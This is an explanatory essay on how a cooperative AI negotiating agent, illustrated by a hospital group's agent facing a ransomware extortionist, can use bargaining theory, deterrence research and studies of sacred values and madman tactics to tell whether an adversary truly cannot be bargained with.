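# How a cooperative AI should respond to adversaries who cannot be bargained with

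## Peaceful bargaining and where it stops working

Cooperative AI is a research field that aims to build AI systems able to reach good joint outcomes with people and other AI systems whose interests partly conflict with their own. Much of the field concerns bargaining. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on the subject written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses the term "peaceful bargaining strategy" for a way of negotiating that avoids destructive conflict and that rational parties prefer to fighting. Such a strategy works only if the other side also prefers a settlement. An unbargainable adversary is an opponent that will not change its behaviour in response to any acceptable offer. It may put one goal above everything else, have fixed its demand in advance, want the harm itself, or be pretending that one of these is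 true.

In an invented example, a hospital group has put an AI agent in charge of its computer systems, including patient records, laboratory software and appointments, and has authorised it to negotiate on the group's behalf. An attacker breaks into the network and threatens to shut the systems down unless the group pays by Friday. The agent does not know who the attacker is, how much damage the attacker can do, or whether payment would end the matter. Clifton suggests similar situations, ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) and hostage-taking, as case studies for conflict between powerful AI systems.

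### Why a deal normally exists

Most of the agent's opponents are nothing like this attacker. Suppose the hospital group and a software supplier both claim the same $100,000, or 100 for short. Either can go to court, where each has an even chance of winning the whole sum and a trial costs each side 10. Going to court is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 to each of them. This is their disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no deal. The supplier gains from any settlement that gives it more than 40, and the hospital group gains from any that gives the supplier less than 60, because that leaves the group more than 40. Both therefore do better than a trial if the supplier gets between 40 and 60. The width of that range, 20, is the total cost of the trial to the two sides.

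The political scientist James Fearon made this argument about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), starting from the puzzle that wars are costly and yet recur. If the whole prize is worth 1, side A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs A an amount a and B an amount b, then war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. Both sides prefer any agreement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and it widens as the costs of fighting rise. In his example, two players divide $100 and can fight for it at a cost of $20 each, which gives a range from about $30 to $70.

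The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the parties estimate it differently. Second, neither side prefers an even chance of all or nothing to a guaranteed half. Third, the prize can be divided. Fearon considers all three mild. He grants that a leader might violate the second, as a compulsive gambler would, and names Hitler as a possible case. He also points out that when a prize is hard to divide, the parties can add side payments, link one issue to another or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did to allocate construction contracts without a war.

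Fanaticism alone does not make the range disappear. Fearon measures the costs of fighting relative to what a side stands to win, so a side that cares enormously about winning has a cost close to zero. If A's cost in the example above were zero, A would insist on 50 instead of 40, but B would still concede up to 60, so a deal would be possible on terms worse for B. For the range to disappear under these assumptions, A must gain something from the fight itself. If fighting were worth an extra 15 to A, A would demand at least 65, but B would concede at most 60. Fearon sets this case aside in a single clause, about states that "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake".

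Bargaining can also fail when the arithmetic shows a bargaining range. If an attacker demanded that the hospitals stop treating some group of patients, such a range might exist, but the agent could not acceptably offer anything inside it.

### Why deals fail anyway

If a range nearly always exists, then fighting needs an explanation, and Fearon finds two that hold for rational parties. One is that the parties have private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose the hospital group and its supplier each believe they have a 70 per cent chance of winning the 100 at stake in court, and a trial would cost each of them 10. Each then values a trial at 60, so together they want 120, but there is only 100 to divide. At these costs, no range exists once the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent.

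The two could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better settlement. Fearon shows that when a weak party can make the same claim as a strong one without penalty, a rational listener learns nothing from it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had a reason to bluff; three days earlier their own foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A party can persuade the other by taking a step so burdensome or risky that a less determined party would not take it, such as mobilising troops, but such a step can itself start the war. The hospital agent has the same difficulty with its attacker. The attacker can easily claim to control the backups, whether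 or not it does. It could prove this convincingly by shutting down one clinic, but that would already do harm.

Clifton reports a result by Fey and Ramsay for two sides that are unsure of each other's strength but know the costs of war. In their model, a settlement that both sides will always accept exists if and only if those costs are large enough, because the settlement has to compensate each side as though it were as strong as it could be.

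The other explanation is the inability to commit, meaning to bind oneself in advance to an action that one might later prefer not to take. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise not to shoot. States face the same problem when attacking first brings a large advantage. No peaceful division is stable if striking first rather than second raises a side's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting. If each side's costs are 10 out of 100, the threshold is 20 percentage points. Shifts in power over time create a similar problem, because a rising state cannot make a believable promise to keep its demands modest once it is strong. A declining state may therefore prefer to fight before it becomes weaker.

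Such problems are common in extortion. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published 1960) describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him, but they may find no way to make that promise binding. The hospital's attacker has the converse problem of making their own promise binding, since a copy of the patient records will be just as useful for a second demand next month.

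Distrust of this kind can rule out any offer. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, notes that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 onward, largely because they did not believe any deal with Hitler would be enforceable. He adds that this explanation of long conflicts has a weakness, since they often end in negotiated settlements. A side that rejects every offer today may therefore still be open to one it can trust.

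Both Fearon and Clifton mention indivisible stakes as a possible third explanation, but neither gives it much weight. Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Two parties can draw lots for something they cannot divide if each trusts the other to accept losing.

### The one-shot threat game

In the lawsuit, a court can hand the supplier the money against the hospital group's will, but in the attack on the hospitals, shutting down the laboratory software does not by itself get the attacker any money. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes taking a thing by force from making its owner give it up. The attacker can only do the latter, so the outcome depends on what the hospital agent expects.

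In a short game that models this situation, the attacker first decides whether to make a threat. If it does, the hospital agent pays or refuses. If the agent refuses, the attacker decides whether to carry out the threat. Clifton gives illustrative payoffs for the first three outcomes below. The last row, added here, assumes that neither side loses anything if the attacker drops the threat.

| Outcome | Hospital group | Attacker |
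|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the agent pays | −5 | 5 |
| Threat, refusal, attack | −10 | −2 |
| Threat, refusal, no attack | 0 | 0 |

The game is solved backward from the last move. Once the agent has refused, the attacker can attack and get −2 or walk away and get 0. Attacking takes effort, risks arrest and can no longer change the agent's decision, so a rational attacker walks away. The agent can foresee this, so it refuses and gets 0 rather than paying and getting −5. The attacker can foresee the refusal too, and gains nothing by making the threat.

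In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In one Nash equilibrium of this game, the attacker plans to strike if the agent refuses, and the agent pays. Paying is the agent's best reply to that plan, and because the agent pays, the attacker never has to carry it out. A subgame perfect equilibrium must also be a Nash equilibrium from every later point in the game onward, including points the players never expect to reach. The attacker's plan fails this test because the attacker would abandon it if the agent refused. A threat or promise is credible when the other side has reason to believe that whoever made it will carry it out, so the attacker's threat is not credible.

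A threat can work even if the agent isn't certain it will be carried out. If the agent thinks the attack will follow a refusal with probability q, it expects to lose 10q by refusing and 5 by giving in. Giving in therefore looks better if q is above one half.

People do carry out threats of this kind, and Clifton gives several reasons. An extortionist who deals with many victims may accept a loss of 2 so that the next victim believes the threat. People also punish at their own expense without any such plan. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. People typically reject splits they find unfair, even though a player who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. Clifton treats this rejection as equivalent to carrying out the threat in the game above. AI agents that learn by interacting with other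 agents might acquire similar habits.

The remaining reason is commitment. Slantchev's *National Security Strategy* (2014) lists three ways to make a threat or promise credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. The attacker might, for instance, install a program that erases the records on Friday unless payment arrives, and give up any means of stopping it. This removes the last step of the game. The agent now gets −5 if it pays and −10 if it refuses, so it does better to pay.

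Such devices also endanger the person who uses them. Schelling points out in *The Strategy of Conflict* that once a threat has failed, the commitment is the only reason left to carry it out. Both sides would then like to undo the commitment, but they disagree about how and may fail to do it. A loophole would let the threatener back out, but if the victim can see it, the threat becomes less believable. Schelling suggests instead dividing the threat into pieces, each small enough that the threatener would be willing to carry it out, so that the early ones make the rest more believable. An attacker might do this by disabling one booking system a day.

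The hospital group can bind itself too. If it has made itself unable to pay, and the attacker knows this, a threat can bring the attacker only 0 or −2, never 5. So refusing is the better policy before any threat is made, even though the group does better to pay once a committed attacker has threatened it. The worst case is that both sides bind themselves without knowing the other has done so, and the attack goes ahead although neither wanted it. Clifton compares this to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each gains by being first to throw away the steering wheel. AI systems, or the people who control them, may rush into commitments for the same reason.

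### Deterrence, compellence, denial and punishment

Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep an adversary from starting something, from compellence, which aims to make an adversary do something. To deter, someone can lay a minefield and wait, preferably forever, leaving the next move to the adversary. To compel, they have to move first, set a deadline, and say how much compliance will be enough. They often have to keep inflicting pain until the adversary complies, so they must be able to bear it as well.

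The attacker's demand for money by Friday is compellence. Every threat needs a matching assurance that compliance will prevent the harm, and Schelling says ordinary blackmailers find this troublesome. If the attacker will publish the records anyway, the agent has no reason to pay. The agent is in the best position before an attack begins. Once the systems are down, it has to make the attacker stop, and Schelling notes that deterring an opponent from continuing something already under way is somewhat like compellence.

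A second distinction, from Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), is between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Torsvoll (2017) explains in a review of the book that denial means persuading an opponent that an attack cannot or probably will not reach its goal, while punishment means threatening unacceptable damage in response. A country may be capable of only one. For example, it might be able to stop an invasion but have no means of hurting the invader at home. The hospital group can deter by denial with offline backups, and by punishment with a believable threat to have the attacker traced and prosecuted.

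Schelling writes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that coercion exploits what the enemy wants and fears, while forcible action is concerned only with the enemy's strength. This distinction matters for adversaries who will not bargain. A threat of prosecution does not deter an attacker who does not mind prison, but backups limit the damage whatever the attacker wants or fears. Backups might not deter such a person, who could attack regardless of the odds, but they would still serve as what Snyder calls defence, which reduces one's own losses after deterrence has failed.

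### The question in AI research

Clifton's agenda brought these ideas from the study of war into AI research. It lists three abilities that could change how powerful actors bargain: making credible commitments, modifying oneself or building successor agents, and modelling other agents. Each ability could help or hurt. For example, two systems that can inspect each other's code can trust promises that two governments could not, but they can also make threats that nobody can withdraw.

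Clifton is not confident that AI systems will bargain peacefully by default. Human overseers may dictate the bargaining and do it badly, training may instil human-like habits, and even rational agents may settle on incompatible terms. The agenda's remedies include surrogate goals, which are harmless extra goals that draw threats away from what the principal really values. In another proposal, each agent commits to carrying out its threat only if the other rejects a particular split. Clifton calls this mechanism brittle because it fails if the two sides use different standards for choosing the split. It would also fail against an opponent who wants no split at all. Clifton concedes that AI systems and their operators will not necessarily behave like the rational agents of game theory, which raises the question of how to respond to an adversary who cannot be bargained with.

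Baumann's master's thesis at University College London, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), comes closer to posing it. He proposes judging learning agents by whether they reach outcomes in which nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. He makes an exception for opponents that defect whatever the agent does, because no method can produce a cooperative outcome against them. He thinks intelligence alone will not remove such opponents, because very capable agents can still have malevolent preferences and incompatible commitments.

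Baumann therefore asks for an agent that can "resist exploitation while avoiding possible escalating conflicts" when it meets a hostile one. Exploitation here means repeatedly gaining at an agent's expense because it keeps cooperating or conceding, and escalation means answering an action with one that is more harmful or harder to reverse. He wants punishments to be proportionate, and warns against the "grim trigger", a rule that ends cooperation for good after one offence. He also sketches a rule by which an agent estimates how cooperative its opponent is and matches that level, or perhaps slightly exceeds it. He leaves experiments with this rule, including experiments against opponents that always defect, to future work, so the thesis offers no evidence yet that the rule meets his requirement.

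The requirement guards against two errors, and the numbers above give a rough idea of how much each one loses. An agent that always pays loses 5 to every attacker, including the bluffers who would have walked away, and its record of paying attracts more attackers. With Clifton's payoffs, an attacker who always carries out refused threats still profits if more than two victims in seven pay. The opposite error is to treat every hard bargainer as impossible to bargain with. An agent that does this takes the supplier to court and destroys 20 that the two could have shared, or it defies a committed attacker and loses 10 where it could have lost 5. Avoiding only one of these errors is easy, since an agent that pays everyone starts no fights and an agent that refuses everyone gives attackers no money.

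## Finding out whether an adversary really cannot be bargained with

To avoid both errors, the hospital agent has to find out why its attacker turns down a reasonable offer. It can learn little from the refusal alone, because a criminal pretending to be reckless, a believer willing to go to prison for a cause, and a program that nobody is watching will all refuse. Firmness may persuade the criminal to make a deal, but it has no effect on the program and may make the believer more determined.

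### Six kinds of adversary

At least six kinds of adversary can look unbargainable from the outside.

An adversary who feigns irrationality wants a deal but hides this to get better terms. For example, an attacker holding a hospital's patient records for ransom may write that prison means nothing to them. But such adversaries tend to avoid recklessness that would hurt their own interests, so the same attacker carefully hides their location and keeps the records intact, because nobody would pay for destroyed records.

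A value-maximizing actor weighs losses but ranks one goal so high that ordinary losses hardly matter. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, calls this having extreme preferences. The term covers minding the losses of war unusually little, valuing the disputed issue unusually highly, and having an unusual taste for risk. People with such preferences are rational by game theory's usual definition, and their use of force is predictable. They ignore threats to their money or safety but react quickly to anything that affects the goal.

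Someone who defends a sacred value refuses to trade it for any material gain. A value-maximizing actor who wants land might accept less of it now for more later, but a person who holds the land sacred may take that suggestion as an insult, and a larger payment as a greater insult.

An adversary may sincerely want a deal but be unable to keep it, either because it would later gain by breaking the deal or because the person who signed cannot control the others on their side. Signs of this problem are a record of broken agreements and a refusal to accept safeguards. McManus explains how it can follow from extreme preferences. If a leader's preferences are extreme on only one issue, an opponent can give way on that issue and expect peace. If they are extreme on every issue, each concession leads to another demand, so the opponent may prefer to fight before the leader grows stronger.

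An adversary who wants the harm itself will not stop in exchange for something else. When attacking hospitals, such an adversary destroys records it could have ransomed, or makes a new demand each time the hospitals meet the last one.

The remaining kind of adversary follows a fixed rule and does not read signals. It may be a program with a timer or a junior official carrying out standing orders. It sends the same reply to different messages and keeps the same schedule whatever the other side does.

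| Adversary | Typical sign | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Feigns irrationality | Recklessness stops where it would be costly | Firmness it finds believable, and a modest deal |
| Value-maximizing actor | Ignores personal losses, reacts to anything touching its goal | Threats and offers that concern the goal, and a low chance of success |
| Defends a sacred value | Offers of money make it angrier | Recognition, an apology, or a comparable sacrifice by the other side |
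| Cannot keep a deal | Broken agreements, refusal of safeguards | Exchange in small steps, or a guarantor |
| Wants the harm itself | Destroys what it could have sold | No offer, only loss of the ability to do harm |
| Follows a fixed rule | Same reply to different messages | Meeting the rule's condition, or physically blocking it |

The kinds overlap, a single organisation can contain several of them, and some people fit none of them well. Beres (2020), writing on nuclear deterrence, calls an adversary irrational if it orders its preferences in an unusual way, and "mad" only if it has no consistent order at all. McManus similarly distinguishes people with extreme preferences from people who sometimes act without weighing consequences, usually out of anger. If only a provocation sets off the anger, an opponent has a reason to avoid provoking them. But giving in to people who may lash out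 at any time does little to make the opponent safer, because the danger no longer depends much on what the opponent does.

### Are fanatics irrational?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration and many analysts held that deterrence would not work against terrorists. Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* (2005) traces this view to three claims: terrorists are irrational, they care too much about their cause to fear punishment, and nobody can find them to punish them.

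One reply to the charge that terrorist groups are irrational is that they usually rank their goals and choose means that serve them, even if not every member does. Evidence from the political scientist Robert Pape indicates that groups took up suicide attacks because such attacks had worked against democracies. Groups also put their interests ahead of doctrine, as al-Qaida did when it cooperated with Iraqi Baathists before the 2003 war. Deterrence requires only that costs and benefits influence an adversary enough, which is much less than full rationality.

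Trager and Zagorcheva regard motivation as the most serious difficulty. They define it as how much a group values its political goals over other things, such as life, liberty, property and social standing. They ask separately whether the state could accommodate any of those goals, and combining the two questions gives four cases.

Ordinary punishment can deter moderately motivated people whether or not their goals overlap with the defender's. Even a fanatical organisation depends on less fanatical people, such as financiers and sponsoring governments. Preparation also takes time. Mohammed Atta began planning and recruiting in Hamburg for the September 2001 attacks as early as 1996. At each stage, a participant compares the expected penalty with the value of a successful attack multiplied by its chance of succeeding. Suppose success is worth 100 to a supporter. An expected penalty just above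 10 is enough to deter them at the outset, when the plan has a 10 per cent chance, but it would have to exceed 90 on the eve of the attack, when the chance is 90 per cent.

When adversaries are extremely motivated but some of their goals are compatible with the state's, threatening their lives or liberty fails, but threatening their cause may work. The US State Department then listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations, and the vast majority cared to some degree more about a local conflict than about the United States. Washington could offer to stay out of a group's local conflict if the group did not help more dangerous organisations, and threaten to tip the balance against it if it did. The hospital agent could look for similar leverage. An intruder who has attacked the hospital group over its animal research may not care about prison but may care a great deal about losing public sympathy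 for the campaign.

The remaining case is a highly motivated group whose preferences are exactly opposed to the state's. Trager and Zagorcheva concede that such groups cannot be deterred, because whatever one side gains the other loses. They think few groups fit this description, and that for the United States only parts of the al-Qaida network seem to. They add that different groups fit it for different states. Whether an adversary can be bargained with therefore depends partly on who is bargaining. A group whose preferences are exactly opposed to its own government's may still have something to negotiate with a foreign one.

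When threatened, such a group may pause its attacks while it prepares a larger one. Trager and Zagorcheva call this "temporary deterrence" and warn that a state can mistake it for success. The pause is useful only if the state uses the time to act. They argue that hardening targets can help against all four kinds of group, since it reduces what an attack can gain.

They answer the third claim, that terrorists have no "return address", in two ways. States that devote enough resources to the search find members of such groups, many of which operate from known bases. A state can also put a group's political goals further out of reach without finding anyone, for example by aiding the government the group is fighting or restricting the group's fund-raising. The more a group cares about its goals, the less willing it is to put them at even slight risk. These arguments are largely about what could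 work and are backed by selected cases, but they do show that willingness to die is poor evidence of indifference to consequences.

The political scientist Janice Gross Stein has been more sceptical of deterrence. With Richard Ned Lebow she developed a critique of it that has political, psychological and practical parts. Lebow summarises deterrence as a theory of "opportunity", in which adversaries look for openings. The political part examines what motivates them to issue a challenge. An adversary who attacks out of fear or desperation, for example, will not lose that motive when the defender closes an opening. Lebow thinks no reformulation of the theory will make it fit observed behaviour better. Stein returned to the subject in a chapter of *Complex Deterrence* (2009) titled "Rational Deterrence against 'Irrational' Adversaries? No Common Knowledge".

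In game theory, something is common knowledge when both sides know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Without common knowledge, an adversary can seem irrational because it has understood the situation differently. The hospital agent may think it has sent a final offer, while the attacker thinks it has received an opening bid and answers accordingly. Trager and Zagorcheva also require that the threatened party understand the threat, so part of their disagreement with the sceptics is about how often that condition holds. The agent should check that the attacker understood its message before calling the attacker irrational.

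### When money makes things worse

The best evidence that sacred values differ from strong preferences comes from the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports how 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, responded to hypothetical peace deals. All opposed the compromises in the deals. Some, whom the paper calls moral absolutists, also rejected any trade on the issue, however great the benefit to their people. They made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and around 80 per cent of the refugees.

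Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal, assigned at random. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version was a two-state treaty under which Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and absorb no refugees. The sweetened version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for 100 years. In the symbolic version, the Palestinians would instead give up any claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This changed little in practice, because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel. In other experiments the sweetener was a yearly payment to each Palestinian family, or a life free of violence.

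The sweetener reduced opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent resistance to the deal. The same pattern appeared among settlers, students and refugees.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among students, the odds of intense anger and disgust were 0.52 times those under the basic deal. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack fell by the same proportion. Intense support for violence among settlers fell by a factor of 0.25. If that factor applies to the odds, as in the other two results, support would drop from half of a group to one in five. The concessions did not make participants more confident that the deal would be carried out, so greater trust does not seem to explain the change.

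Participants reacted to hypothetical deals, and what people say about violence often differs from what they do. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction, and even with these tests one of the comparisons among settlers was weak (p of about 0.06). The reversal is still hard to explain as ordinary bargaining, since someone just holding out for a better offer would not get angrier when the offer improved.

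Earlier laboratory studies, mostly with North American students, had suggested that many such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people compromise on them when the consequences of refusing are serious enough. Ginges and colleagues tested this with participants who had a real stake. They agree that sacred values are not infinitely valuable, since people can trade one against another. As an example, they quote a Hamas spokesman, Ghazi Hamad, who said in a 2006 interview, "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948, and then we can talk". *Reframing Sacred Values* extends the work with interviews of leaders as well as surveys of the public, and proposes ways of presenting an issue that make agreement easier.

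So the hospital agent may still be able to bargain with an intruder who holds a sacred value, but a larger payment is the wrong offer. If the intruder objects to animal research, a public acknowledgement that the animals suffer might achieve more than money. Anger at an offer is evidence of a sacred value, but people can fake anger.

### Why it pays to pretend

An opponent who never gives way forces the other side to choose between conceding and getting nothing. A flexible bargainer therefore gains if others mistake them for a stubborn one. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses how far this pretence can succeed.

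Suppose two players divide a prize worth 1. Each is truly stubborn with a small probability z and otherwise flexible. A stubborn player always demands the same share and accepts nothing less. Flexible players can imitate a stubborn one by making the same demand. If the two demands add up to more than 1, each player waits for the other to give in, and either can do so at any moment by accepting what the other's demand leaves. A player who instead proposes a compromise reveals that they are flexible. The opponent, who may still be stubborn, then has a strong reason to keep waiting, so the player who proposed the compromise gives in almost at once.

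In *Bargaining and Reputation*, a set of lecture notes on the model, Levin (2006) derives how fast players concede. Suppose both players demand the same share a, which is more than half, and both discount the future at rate r per period. A player who gives in now receives 1 − a. Waiting delays that payoff, which loses the player r(1 − a) per period. If the opponent gives in first, the player receives a instead, a gain of 2a − 1. If the opponent gives in at rate λ, waiting gains the player an average of λ(2a − 1) per period.

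In equilibrium the cost and the gain must be equal. If waiting paid more than it cost, nobody would give in, and if it paid less, flexible players would give in immediately. Setting r(1 − a) equal to λ(2a − 1) gives

λ = r(1 − a) / (2a − 1).

If each player demands 60 per cent and the discount rate is 0.1, each gives in at a rate of λ = 0.1 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.2, or 20 per cent per period.

Only flexible players ever give in. If a player gives in at a rate of λ per period, the probability that they are still holding out after t periods is e^(−λt). This probability cannot fall below z, the chance that the player was stubborn from the start, so concessions stop at time T = −ln(z)/λ. Anyone still holding out then is truly stubborn. If z is 5 per cent and λ is 0.2, T is about 15 periods. Most contests end much sooner, and when both sides give in at that rate, half are over in less than two periods.

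The model also shows that it can take a long time to learn whether an opponent is truly stubborn, because flexible opponents pretend to be. If they never pretended, a single refusal would be enough to tell. After t periods, the probability that an opponent who is still holding out is truly stubborn is z·e^(λt), which starts at 5 per cent, rises to about 14 per cent after five periods and 37 per cent after ten, and reaches 100 per cent only after fifteen.

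Delay leaves everyone worse off. A flexible player is indifferent between giving in at once and waiting, so on average they get 0.4, the same as if they gave in at once. Two flexible players together expect 0.8 from a prize worth 1, and they lose the other fifth to delay. In this example the loss does not depend on how common stubbornness is. If z were 1 per cent instead of 5, each player would still expect 0.4, but the contest could last 23 periods.

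Pretending to be stubborn helps most when the two sides differ in reputation or patience. Suppose the hospitals think there is a 5 per cent chance that the attacker is truly stubborn, while the attacker thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that the hospitals are. The hospitals then have to give in immediately 80 per cent of the time, and the attacker can expect 0.56 of the prize instead of 0.4. Impatience has a similar effect. If each side has a 5 per cent chance of being stubborn but the hospitals are twice as impatient as the attacker, they give in immediately about 78 per cent of the time. Exaggerated demands are a disadvantage. If the attacker asks for 90 per cent of the prize and the hospitals ask for 60, with equal patience and the same 5 per cent chance on each side, the attacker has to back down immediately about 89 per cent of the time.

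Abreu and Gul assume both players know how patient each one is and how common each kind of stubbornness is, but an agent facing an unknown attacker knows neither. When each side can imitate stubborn players with many different demands, delay disappears as truly stubborn players become very rare, and the more patient player gets the larger share. The stubborn player in this model is also easier to deal with than some of the adversaries above, because meeting the demand ends the dispute, whereas an attacker who wants the harm itself would carry on.

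### The madman strategy

Richard Nixon tried this kind of pretence on the North Vietnamese. He told his aide H. R. Haldeman that he wanted them to believe he "might do anything to stop the war", and called this his Madman Theory. Daniel Ellsberg had set out the logic in a 1959 lecture, when he was a nuclear strategist. According to McManus, Ellsberg described a blackmailer who is either unpredictable, so that opponents think him "at least 1% likely to do anything", or predictable but with strange preferences, such as indifference to losses in war. Ellsberg later said he had meant the theory as a warning about America's adversaries, not as a recommendation.

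If the threatened harm is large, a one per cent chance that paying will prevent it can be enough to make paying look better. If paying costs the hospitals 5 and the attack would cost them 1,000, any chance above one in 200 is enough.

McManus argues, however, that such a reputation also makes it harder to believe that giving in will bring peace, unless the madness seems limited to one issue. British policy in 1938 fits this argument. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, called Hitler "half mad" in early September, but told his cabinet after meeting him that he showed "no signs of insanity". British officials thought Hitler's preferences were extreme but believed, or at least hoped, that they concerned only the unification of Germans. Britain and France let him take the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler was calculating, as the officials thought, but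 he wanted more than they had believed, and German troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2020) tests statistically whether a reputation for madness deters opponents. The results given here are the ones McManus corrected after finding a coding error. One analysis covers 62,384 observations, each of a pair of leaders in a given year, and looks at who started a militarised dispute with whom. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to be targeted than leaders with none. A slight reputation also raised the risk, though by much less.

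In her other analysis, which covers 759 disputes, targets responded with military action more often when the challenger had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation seemed to help challengers only when their country held less than about 40 per cent of the two sides' combined military power. McManus suggests that opponents resist because they don't trust a mad leader to leave them alone afterwards, and that they worry less about this when the leader's country is weaker. In the main model, leaders with a strong reputation for madness were themselves less likely than others to respond with force when challenged. This result weakens in some of her alternative tests, but it gives little support to the idea that leaders with such a reputation behave more aggressively.

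Such data cannot fully separate the effects of a reputation for madness from those of the behaviour that earned it, since leaders who quarrel with their neighbours tend to make enemies and also come to be seen as mad. McManus controls for recent disputes and other factors, but an experiment can vary the reputation alone. In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments and found that perceived madness gives leaders a limited advantage against foreign adversaries but significantly harms them at home, which may cancel the benefit.

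The two sets of results are compatible if a little apparent madness helps in a single confrontation but does damage over a longer relationship. The tactic can also fail because opponents aren't convinced. McManus reports that in the cases Sechser and Fuhrmann examined, Nixon, Nikita Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership all failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. In the MIT Center for International Studies' *Do madman tactics work?*, Samuel Seitz blames the usual failure of such tactics on problems of signalling, credibility and reassurance.

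A criminal who will never deal with the hospitals again needs a good reputation less than a head of state does. The hospital agent should therefore expect more pretence from anonymous attackers than there has been in the history of diplomacy.

### Cheap tests and the cost of a wrong verdict

The agent can begin with tests that take little effort. It can ask the attacker a question that a prepared script would not cover, and ask them to restate the hospitals' last offer in their own words. Identical replies to different messages suggest a fixed rule, while a garbled restatement suggests that the attacker misunderstood the offer. The agent can also ask the police and other victims whether this attacker kept earlier agreements. Finally, it can check what the attacker has done with the access they already have, since someone who wants money has a reason to keep the records usable.

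The agent can learn more from a small exchange, such as asking the attacker to restore one laboratory file before talks continue. Suppose one attacker in ten wants the harm itself, and that 10 per cent of those attackers would restore the file, compared with 80 per cent of the others. If the attacker refuses, the probability that they want the harm rises from 10 to 33 per cent. A second refusal would raise it to 69 per cent if the two refusals were independent. They probably aren't, because an attacker who is feigning irrationality will refuse both times on purpose. The agent would learn more from a different test, one the attacker can't fake without giving up something they value, than from repeating the first.

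Making small offers in different forms helps the agent tell the other kinds of adversary apart. If the attacker reacts with anger to a modest payment and with interest to a public acknowledgement, a sacred value is probably involved. If they ignore both but respond to something that affects their cause, they are more likely a value-maximizing actor. The agent can test whether an attacker can keep a deal by proposing an exchange in stages, or payment through a third party who holds the money until the systems are back. An attacker who plans to cheat has a reason to refuse these safeguards. The agent should not use insults or ultimatums as tests, because an angry response to them does not show how the attacker would have behaved unprovoked.

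The agent should record what evidence would overturn each judgment it makes about an adversary. If it has judged that an attacker wants the harm, it would be strong evidence against that judgment if the attacker handed over a working decryption key before getting anything in return. A quiet week would not be strong evidence, since the attacker may be using it to prepare. If an attacker thought to be following a fixed rule moves a deadline in response to a message, that judgment is in doubt. And if a supposed bluffer destroys something valuable and suffers a real loss by doing so, the agent has reason to reconsider.

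The harm from misjudging an adversary depends on the mistake. If the agent mistakes a sacred value for greed, its higher offers strengthen the opposition they were meant to reduce. If it mistakes a value-maximizing actor for someone who wants the harm itself, it gives up the one kind of leverage that might have worked. It may also push the attacker toward more dangerous allies, as Trager and Zagorcheva fear happens when states use force against groups with local aims. If it treats a program as a person, it wastes time, which may be short with a deadline on Friday.

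Under the earlier payoffs, hospitals that pay 5 to an attacker who cannot keep a deal suffer the attack anyway and lose 15 in total, when they would have lost 10 by refusing. If they refuse a committed attacker who would have kept the deal, they lose 10 instead of 5. Either mistake adds 5 to their losses, so on these figures alone the agent should act on whichever possibility is more likely.

When an attacker might be bluffing, the risk of refusing to pay depends on how bad the attack would be. Paying a bluffer wastes 5. Refusing an attacker who means it loses 5 more than paying would if the attack does 10 in damage, but 95 more if it does 100. If the damage would be 100, any chance above 5 per cent that the threat is real makes paying look better, so even an unconvincing bluff can work. Working backups that cut the loss to 10 would let the agent refuse the same attacker while being much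 less sure that the threat is a bluff.

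## Deciding what to concede and when to refuse

Once the hospital agent has some idea of whom it faces, it has to decide how much to concede. This depends on whether the other side has a claim to what is in dispute. The software supplier has one, since it might win the 100 in court. The attacker is committing extortion, since it has no claim to the money it demands for removing a danger it created.

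The line between extortion and bargaining is not always clear. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives the example of a negotiator who will not settle for less than $80. This seems close to blackmail, but a request for $50 seems reasonable, and so does a barista's refusal to hand over a $3.95 coffee for free. One workable test is to ask what the other side would do if the agent could never pay. A bank that threatens to repossess a house would still do so, because selling the house recovers the loan. The attacker, however, would have had no reason to touch the laboratory software. As *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, giving in to extortion also encourages others to try it, while a successful bargain gives nobody a reason to do harm.

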